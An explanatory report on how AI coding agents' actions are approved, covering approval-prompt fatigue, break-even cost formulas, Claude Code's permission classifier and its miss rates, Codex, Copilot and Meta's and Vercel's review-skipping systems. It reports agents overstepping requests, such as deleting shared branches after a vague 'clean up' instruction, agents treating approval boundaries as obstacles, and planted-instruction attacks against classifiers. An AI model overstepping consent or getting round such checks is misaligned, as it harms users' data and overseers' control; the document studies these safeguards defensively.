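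A plan also gives the user more information than most approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products ask for approval and finds that most prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, 31 of which involved a prompt that gave the user too little information. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the tool had approved the action automatically, in some cases because the user had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them.

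Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed, also seem to be more careful with actions. Wu and colleagues found that these developers less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Developers who knew about security incidents seemed less careful. Of those who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

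A better approval prompt would show what the command will change and whether anyone can reverse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends making reversibility clearer, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. It also warns tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A tool that offers to stop asking after forty approvals in a row may be relying on approvals the user gave without careful review.

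Requiring a review of everything doesn't ensure that anyone looks closely, as Vercel's undocumented approvals suggest. Meta tried adding a reviewer only where the risk seemed highest. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomized trial on 15,794 proposed changes, the 5% that a model scored as most likely to cause a production incident. For about half, Meta automatically assigned an additional reviewer, chosen for recent work on the same files and with the change's author. Authors who tried to merge their changes without a suitable approval saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

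With the extra reviewer:

- Authors abandoned their changes 13% more often.
- The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%.
- Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, but did not reject significantly more changes.
- The time from proposing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%.

So the extra attention changed what authors did and took very little time. Whether it prevented any incidents is unknown. According to the paper, comments and risk scores are stand-ins for the real outcome, and authors may have responded to the warning itself. The trial also concerned code under review, which people can read at their own pace, whereas a permission prompt holds up an agent in the middle of a task.

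### Running a command by hand

No experiment appears to have compared how careful engineers are when they run a coding agent's command themselves and when they only click to approve it. Older research on automation supports only part of the idea that running the command makes them more careful.

According to Bainbridge, operators who control a plant by hand notice abnormal readings on the instruments they need for their task, but may be as bad as anyone else at noticing changes on the others. By analogy, an engineer who works out how to drop a column has to look at the table, and may see that it holds loyalty points. An engineer who pastes in a command the agent wrote doesn't have to look at anything, much like an operator copying numbers into a log.

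The person also needs context. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone whose work is interrupted by an agent's request has had no such preparation, whether the request is to click or to paste. Skills also fade without practice, so an engineer who rarely changes a database by hand may make mistakes that the agent wouldn't.

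Engineers probably take more care when executing a step by hand if they have to find something out first. For example, a company could ask the engineer how many rows a command will delete, and refuse to run it if the answer is far off. Retyping the table's name would be more like logging the deletion than checking it. Without better evidence, the main advantage of having a person execute the step is still that the agent can't go ahead if the prompt fails.

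### The break-even point

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *h*, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong actions that the check stops
- *c*, the cost of the check

On average, a check prevents a loss of *p* × *h* × *L*. It pays when:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *h* × *L* shows that the check is worthwhile when the error probability *p* is above *c* / (*h* × *L*). Suppose a check costs $10, which is six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and a wrong action would cost $1 million. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the check pays if *p* is above $10 / (0.136 × $1 million), or about 1 error in 13,600 actions.

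| Who checks | Catch rate | Break-even error rate if the loss is $1 million | If the loss is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 136 |
| The same, after 50 prompts | About 5% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| The same, added to the classifier | 0.57% | 1 in 570 | 1 in 6 |
| A participant in Yan's experiment who approved every action | 59.6% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600 |

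The last column could describe the same system with a tested backup, where the agent has to make mistakes a hundred times as often before the same check is worthwhile.

A person who works alongside the classifier adds only the 6 catches in 1,053 that the classifier missed, so the threshold rises to about 1 in 570. Here *p* is the error rate before the classifier blocks anything. Few companies would knowingly let an agent with an error rate that high risk a $1 million loss. But with only six cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 by chance alone, which would put the threshold between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,200.

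The six may also understate what an informed user adds. In a separate test on 52 real cases of Claude going further than its user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether that meant overwriting the branch's history, whereas a paid tester shown a planted command had no intentions of their own to compare it with. Anthropic says the classifier is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and this evidence seems to support that.

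The $10 figure is high for a click. Yan's participants handled 18 prompts in 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds each, which comes to 22 cents at $100 an hour. At that price, even a check that catches 13.6% of errors would be worth its cost if more than 1 in about 620,000 actions were an error. But this calculation leaves out how each prompt affects the person's response to the next one, so it can't by itself justify a prompt for nearly every action.

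Suppose a session contains one important step, with a 1% chance of an error that would lose $1 million. If 50 trivial prompts beforehand cut the person's chance of catching that error from 17% to 5%, the average extra loss is 0.12 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $1,200. That is $24 per trivial prompt, about a hundred times the cost of the click. The calculation assumes that the prompts caused the whole decline, which they may not have, but even a tenth of that effect would cost more than the clicks.

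### Delay and false refusals

A check can also hold up a good action or stop it altogether. Let *d* be the average cost of the delay, *f* the chance that the checker refuses a correct action, and *r* the cost of such a refusal. The check then pays when:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

The factor (1 − *p*) is the chance that the action was already correct, and it is close to 1 for a reasonably reliable agent.

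Mistaken refusals also add to the cost of a check. Yan's participants who reviewed every action refused 5.9% of the actions the task required. If each mistaken refusal costs $50 in rework, that adds about $3 to the average check. If the agent also sits idle until someone answers, at an average cost of $10, a check costs about $23 instead of $10. For a $1 million loss, the break-even point then moves from 1 in 13,600 to about 1 in 5,900 for the testers, and from 1 in 570 to about 1 in 250 for a person added to the classifier.

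Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. At the same $50 per block, that would average 20 cents an action. The real cost is probably lower still, because the agent usually finds another way after a block.

The harm from delay varies far more than the other downsides of a person's check. Waiting does almost no harm when the agent would be dropping an unused column overnight, but it could do great harm when the agent would be stopping a program that is corrupting customer records.

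One check can also cover several actions. If it costs $10 for an engineer to read a 40-step plan, the check costs 25 cents per step. But reading the plan catches only the mistakes that show up in it. The engineer might object to "remove unused columns", but the plan may not show that the agent will later choose to remove the column with the loyalty points.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a value for *p*, which nobody knows for a new kind of action. With a $10 check, a 13.6% catch rate and a $1 million loss, the check is well worth its cost if the agent errs once in 1,000 actions, but not if it errs once in a million. A company that can't tell which rate is closer has to decide on other grounds until it has enough of a record to estimate *p*. An attacker can also change the rate, for example by planting instructions in a bug report. Because such attacks don't arrive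 at random, a *p* measured on ordinary work is a poor guide to the errors they cause.

Average cost is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 million costs $1,000 on average, which a big company could treat as an ordinary expense. The same loss would bankrupt a company worth $5 million, and no savings on the other 99,999 actions would make up for it. The smaller company has good reason to pay for a check even if it costs more than the average loss it prevents, or to withhold the credential that would let the agent cause the loss.

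The loss may also fall on someone else. A company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low for an email that falsely tells customers their data has leaked. It could add an estimate of the customers' losses, but the customers haven't agreed to take the risk.

Review can have benefits even when the reviewer finds no mistake. Paraspatki and colleagues note that at Meta it spreads coding practices and knowledge of particular code among engineers. Someone who has read recent changes to a system is better placed to repair it later. In the formula, that reading appears only as a cost.

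Finally, some checks guard against dishonest people rather than an agent's errors. When two engineers must agree before anyone changes the code that calculates refunds, the second is there partly in case the first is dishonest. The relevant probability is the chance of fraud, which stays the same however reliable the agent becomes.

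## What coding tools let agents do without asking

Engineers can carefully review only a few actions a day, so a coding tool has to pick those out from the hundreds that don't need review. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published the mode's rules and error rates. By November 2026, it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

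In auto mode, Claude Code rarely asks the user anything. Most actions run immediately, and a permission classifier checks the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

### What runs without a check

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has already allowed, unless the permission is broad enough to cover almost any code.
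2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the team can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the starting of further agents.

A user or company can add rules that apply before the classifier. An ask rule always prompts for permission, and a deny rule always blocks the action.

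For the ten-step database repair, the defaults in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* work out roughly like this:

| Step | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 1. Read logs | Local files open freely, but the classifier checks a command that fetches logs from the live system |
| 2. Edit code | Runs freely inside the project |
| 3. Run tests | The classifier checks the command, unless the user has already allowed it |
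| 4 and 5. Push a branch, open a pull request | Allowed, unless the content includes secrets or breaks another rule |
| 6. Merge | Blocked if no person has approved the pull request |
| 7 and 8. Change the live table, deploy | Blocked |
| 9. Replace a database key | Blocked if it means writing to the company's store of secrets |
| 10. Email customers | No general rule, so the classifier judges whether the email fits the request |

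If an employee typed only "fix the slow database", the agent would probably open a pull request and leave the production system unchanged. Stopping there is sensible because most mistakes up to that point are easy to reverse.

Claude Code now allows pushes straight to the main shared branch by default, although it still checks their content. The early-2026 version blocked them. If a team automatically deploys whatever reaches that branch, such a push is also a release, so the team should add an ask rule for pushes or have the server refuse unreviewed changes.

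### Four groups of blocked actions

The early-2026 version had more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic put into four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage or force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server.
- Weakening security, for example by turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching for usable credentials or sending data to a service the user never named.
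- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to production or deleting a job the agent didn't create.

The first group mainly covers irreversible actions and actions with external effects. The rules on security and trust boundaries mostly limit what an agent can access, and they cover several steps that widen access, such as turning off logs. The last group protects other people's systems and the separation of duties.

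Later versions of Claude Code have added many rules, including ones that block an agent from approving its own pull request, disabling a project's automated checks or deleting a test that guards a security feature. Claude Code also blocks changes to a production feature flag, a switch that turns part of a product on or off for users. A rule that blocked only irreversible actions would probably allow that change, because a flag is easy to switch back.

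### How the classifier reads consent

Most of these blocks depend on what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

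The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. According to Anthropic, the user has to describe the exact action, so "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

A request that specific comes close to human approval because the user has agreed to one particular action, though before seeing the command. The classifier also can't detect an unwise request. If an employee types "drop the `points` column from the live customer table" without knowing that it holds loyalty points, the consent is clear, but the points are still lost.

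Users can also forbid actions in the conversation. If someone types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. But like any instruction given this way, the restriction can be lost in a long session, whereas a deny rule can't.

The classifier judges consent from the user's messages and the agent's actions, without seeing the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This should help in cases like the cybersecurity incidents, where a monitor accepted an agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when Anthropic included explanations and results. When given only the agent's actions, it missed the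 fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up, because the results are hidden.

### Hard denials

A few blocks stay in place even if the user tells the agent to proceed. Anthropic calls these hard denials. The only built-in one covers data exfiltration (sending code, secrets or other private data outside the systems the company trusts). According to Anthropic, the user can proceed only by switching out of auto mode or running the command personally.

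An action is human-executed in the strict sense only if a person runs the command themselves. In manual mode, the agent still runs the command once the user approves it.

By default, the user can clear the block on deleting a production table by asking for exactly that, so it is not a hard denial. Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats leaks more strictly. One good reason is that a backup may restore a table but can't undo a leak.

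Companies can add their own hard denials. For actions an agent must never take, however, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in administrator-controlled settings, because it applies before the classifier and nobody can override it from a conversation. Ordinary blocks are weaker because individual developers can add exceptions to them. Withholding the credential an action needs is stronger than a deny rule because it doesn't depend on Claude Code's settings.

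### When auto mode returns to asking

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Bad luck is unlikely to cause such a pause. If the classifier blocked harmless actions at random 0.4% of the time, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual cause of repeated blocks.

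This fallback helps only with actions the classifier recognizes as suspicious. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the count doesn't rise and nobody sees a prompt. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and Claude continues with the rest of the task. The early-2026 version ended the run instead.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first published error rates are for the early-2026 version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier has a quick first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks only what the first one flagged.

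| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from Anthropic staff) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a mistaken block costs $50, the second stage saves about $4 an action on average, because it avoids 8.1 mistaken blocks in every 100 actions. But it also misses an extra 10.4% of harmful actions. If each of those would cost $1 million, the second stage saves money overall only when fewer than about 1 action in 26,000 is harmful.

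For ordinary coding that seems reasonable, because most mistakes cost far less than $1 million. For production databases, a company might prefer the stricter stage, and it can get part of that effect by adding ask rules for database commands. But the sample has only 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Newer figures come from different kinds of tests:

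- In the August experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands.
- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed.
- Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 attempts to mislead agents through planted instructions. None succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

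The last result is limited evidence about the classifier, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all of the attempts without it. Only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran with no permission checks. None of the three tests repeats the earlier test on overreaching actions. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and may well be better at judging consent, but these results don't show that it is.

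The classifier also has trouble with commands whose effects depend on a file it hasn't seen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, a faulty build file makes it delete the source code and its history. A person or model that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

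Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with a saved starting point, then shows a reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the saved state. On 102 tasks in which a tool that looked harmless destroyed a protected file, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it was tested with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so its result doesn't apply to Anthropic's product. Caper also can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, such as an email sent to customers.

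### Anthropic's advice on production

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally leaves it to the user to notice when a session has reached that point.

Some users set much the same limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

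Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. Still, two of the three added a check for effects on other people, which the default rules cover less thoroughly. Magnussen's rule would stop the customer email in step 10 of the database repair. Leaving auto mode helps only if the user then reads the prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly didn't.

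### Codex, Copilot and a research system

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. On a user's own computer, the operating system typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under one common setting, Codex works freely inside those limits and asks before going beyond them. These requests go to the user by default, but users can choose to send eligible ones to a reviewing agent.

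A sandbox can contain a command without analyzing it, but it can't protect the files inside the sandbox. The faulty build file could still delete source code in the workspace.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four things the reviewing agent should block: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broad or lasting damage to security, and destructive actions with a serious risk of irreversible harm. The list is very similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI uses a separate agent for review because an agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle.

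OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with the reviewing agent than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, but most requests may be harmless, so that rate doesn't show whether it is careful. In the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against Codex with the reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version.

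GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has firmer limits on where its work can go. It can access only the repository it is working in and doesn't merge its own work, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that it can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`.

When Copilot pushes code, the repository's automated workflows, such as tests and releases, wait until a person with write access clicks a button to approve them. Those workflows may hold credentials that Copilot lacks, so the approval also limits its code's access to those credentials. An administrator can remove this requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

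*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers. An agent can edit the user's project and data folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter its own permissions. It also has to ask before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

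In one case, an attempt to reconstruct the first image of a black hole failed twice. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing software and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user typed two requests in the chat. The approvals evidently didn't slow the work much, but the system's users so far have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already know the software.

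The table sets out these defaults. The companies don't sort their rules by the four criteria, so the labels in brackets are an interpretation.

| Tool | Runs freely | Needs approval | Not possible under these settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Reading, and editing project files (irreversibility) | Most other commands, from the classifier (all four criteria) | Sending private data outside (external effect, irreversibility) |
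| Codex, asking on request | Work inside the sandbox (credential scope) | Leaving the sandbox or using the network, from the user or a reviewing agent (credential scope, external effect) | Crossing those limits without approval (credential scope) |
| Copilot cloud agent | Edits and pushes to its own branches (irreversibility) | Running automated workflows, from a person (credential scope) | Reaching other repositories (credential scope), merging its own work (accountability) |
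| Pegasus AI Studio | Reading, and editing project and data folders (irreversibility) | Writing elsewhere (credential scope) and submitting computations (external effect, accountability), from the user | Using permissions the user lacks (credential scope, accountability) |

Copilot, Pegasus AI Studio, Codex and auto mode all let an agent edit project files without asking. They differ most in who approves the next step. Copilot and Pegasus AI Studio require a person, Codex allows either a person or a model, and auto mode normally uses a model. Pegasus AI Studio runs every agent under its user's identity. This makes clear who is responsible for a computation, but it also gives the agent access to everything its user can reach, as Kiro had at Amazon.

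A simpler design labels actions by how easily someone can reverse them. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype for agents that browse the web and run code, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires a person's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button falls in between, so a language model decides whether a click needs approval. This middle category is broad, since a click might open a menu or place an order.

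### Approval in published agent loops

Some developers now write specifications, called loops, that let an agent work through repeated rounds of a task without new instructions. Each loop states the goal, how the agent should check its work and when it should stop. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) read all 50 loops in one public catalogue and found that 18 (36%) included human approval. Those approvals clustered around actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production.

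The other 32 loops aren't necessarily unsafe. A loop that adds tests until they cover the whole program may never do anything that needs approval, and the survey doesn't report how many loops without approval include a dangerous step. Macedo was also the only person to classify the loops, which came from a single catalogue that isn't a random sample. The placement of the approvals is more informative than the percentage, since the people who wrote the loops put approvals largely where the tool makers do.

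The main check on the finished work was an automatic test or a fixed rule in 70% of the loops, and a person in only one. Macedo argues that a person should approve the irreversible step and let routine ones run without approval, partly because people trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

A team that adopts a loop with the line "ask before deleting anything in production" should also add an ask rule for commands that delete things there, because the line alone doesn't enforce anything.

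## Who approves merges and releases in organizations

A coding tool's permission settings cover one user's session. Merging and releasing affect everyone who works on the code or uses the product, so organizations usually have separate rules for them. Many require a second engineer to approve each pull request, and the server that stores the code blocks the merge until one does.

AI agents have made that rule harder to keep. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that in one year, the average change that people merged at Meta grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, the two increases roughly tripled the amount of code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large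 groups had thousands waiting.

### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta responded by letting some changes merge without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts each change through a series of checks and sends any change that fails to a person. The main steps are:

1. RADAR sorts changes by author and source. If an automated program makes a fixed, mechanical edit, Meta can approve the program once and let its changes skip the later AI review. If an AI model writes the edit, RADAR examines each change separately.
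2. RADAR checks the record of the source. Meta's AI tool for routine maintenance works from saved instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them (reverting means undoing a merged change). A human author needs a suitable role and an on-call rotation, so that someone is on duty if the change breaks something.
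3. RADAR excludes some code altogether. This covers open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial reporting, and code that needs extra reviews for another reason.
4. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%. An AI-written one typically has to be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a runbook with a strong record.
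5. A language model reads the code. It has to classify every edit as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds a bug, a security hole or another sign of risk, a person reviews the change.
6. Automatic checks, such as tests, have to give an acceptable result.
7. An automated change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

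If a human-written change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have it reviewed later, or merge it without review if it also meets stricter criteria. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

The waiting period for automated changes gives people time to veto them, so it helps only if somebody looks at the changes. Meta lets its most trusted runbooks merge up to 2,000 changes a day. At a minute each, one engineer would need about 33 hours to look through a day's output. Engineers could probably notice a runbook that kept making bad changes, but they would be unlikely to find a single bad change among 2,000.

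### What Meta's results can show

At Meta, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

This comparison can't show that removing human review is safe, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. We would expect those changes to cause fewer problems than the rest even if people reviewed them all.

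The risk score alone could produce much of the gap. Adams and colleagues illustrate its purpose with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the score worked that well, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's other checks then remove more risky changes.

The figures also cover everything RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 changes it didn't merge, so they are not the revert and incident rates of unreviewed code.

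To measure the effect of review, Meta would have to randomly assign human reviewers to half of the changes that pass every check. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. This conclusion is more relevant than the ratios, but the company that built the system reached it in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

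Even so, Meta may be right to skip these reviews, since a low enough incident rate can justify dropping even a good reviewer. Meta published only the ratio between the incident rates of RADAR and ordinary changes, so suppose for illustration that 1 in 1,000 ordinary changes causes an incident. RADAR's rate would then be 1 in 50,000. If a $10 review caught half of RADAR's incidents, it would pay for itself only when an incident cost more than $1 million. A company that wants to copy RADAR needs to know its own absolute incident rate.

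Meta saved some time. The median time a change spent in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. (The paper also reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible for a duration. It presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.)

### Vercel's trial

Vercel compared low-risk changes that skipped review with low-risk changes that were reviewed, so its trial comes closer to isolating the reviewer's effect. The trial covered a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week.

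Before the trial, over half of approvals at Vercel had no comments, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. The lack of comments doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, since someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, but it led Vercel to ask what the reviews were protecting against.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. An AI model first labelled every pull request as high or low risk without affecting anything, while the company spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. Finally, low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer. The company had decided beforehand to stop if any of these happened:

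- The share of changes it reverted rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%.
- Rollbacks, which return the live service to an earlier version, exceeded 7.2 a week.
- The team turned against the system.

Setting the limits in advance made a bad result harder to explain away, but the revert limit was loose. If it applied to all changes, Vercel would have reached it only by reverting about 6% of the unreviewed changes.

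Vercel merged 58% of pull requests without a human reviewer. It reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. This is reassuring, but changes weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Engineers could still ask for a review, and Vercel reports that 43% of low-risk changes got a voluntary one. The 513 reviewed changes make up the same share, so they seem to be the ones for which someone wanted a second opinion, and they may have been harder. The difference could also be luck, since two reverts scattered at random among the 1,184 changes would both land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

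A sample of 671 can rule out frequent problems. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes is probably no higher than 0.6%. At the trial's pace, that rate would mean a little over one revert a week, which most teams could accept if the mistakes were in page layouts.

The sample is much too small to rule out rare but serious losses. If 1 in 5,000 unreviewed changes caused such a loss, a trial of 671 changes would have an 87% chance of including none. But Vercel's repository would merge about 12,000 unreviewed changes a year, so the company could expect two or three such losses annually. The same limit applies to the marketing software company Customer.io. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI had approved 500 changes there with no production incidents, but that result is compatible with an incident rate of up to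 about 0.8%.

Vercel therefore relies on a list of changes that a person must approve to prevent disasters. The model should label changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high-risk, which sends them to a person. It gives that label to 92% of security changes and 93% of data integrity changes, so about one security change in 12 gets a low-risk label. Some of these may be harmless, and two fixed rules catch others. A person must approve any change to 100 or more files and any change to a path that Vercel has reserved for named reviewers.

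People didn't catch everything either. During the trial, one rollback of a change to how the site redirects visitors was tied to an incident. The model had labelled that change high-risk, and a person reviewed and approved it anyway. One case can't establish how good Vercel's reviewers are, but it does show that sending a change to the right person doesn't guarantee they will catch the problem.

There is some evidence that reviewers did better with less to read. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that people approved without real scrutiny fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

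### Stricter rules at Amazon and in small teams

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on changes made with AI help. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The reports followed four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. Roytburg recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone removed that reference before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

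Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's denial and the executive's note could both be accurate if the extra friction applied to all critical deployments, whether or not anyone had used AI.

If engineers use AI for nearly everything, nearly every change is "AI-assisted", and a rule like the reported one makes senior engineers read them all. Sorting changes by what they could damage, as Meta and Vercel do, leaves them fewer to read. But a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, which a risk score based on the code probably couldn't detect.

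Some small teams don't let agents merge anything. Mikhalev (October 2026) and Hutchison, in *The Agent That Never Merges* (September 2026), describe such policies. The rule is easy to enforce, because the team can withhold merge permission, and it is practical at a small scale. Reviewing 10 pull requests a day at 10 minutes each takes under two hours a day. At the same speed, Vercel's 400 a week would take 67 hours.

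The person who gives the merge command may not have read the code being merged. *mergedog* (2026) is a tool for the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library. It takes a pull request that a person has approved, waits for the tests, checks whether any failures are real and fixes simple ones. A person then types the command to merge. If the tool has edited the code since the approval, that person should review the changes.

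### AI approvals that count

Since September 2026, GitHub has let organizations count an approval by its AI reviewer, Copilot, towards the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so that Copilot can approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

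Copilot's opinion appears in every review whether or not it counts, so a team could compare that opinion with its engineers' decisions for a few months before letting it count. The team should also check whether Copilot can approve changes it wrote itself.

In May 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR that would approve changes only from maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files. PyTorch says the system isn't meant to lower the project's standard for merging. By November, it was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

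PyTorch's other norms help explain the restriction. When AI writes code in place of a person, the project expects a human to read every line and take responsibility for it. In May it did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code into its main repository. So GreenLight can remove the second reader, but the author is supposed to have read the code already, though the system can't verify that a maintainer did.

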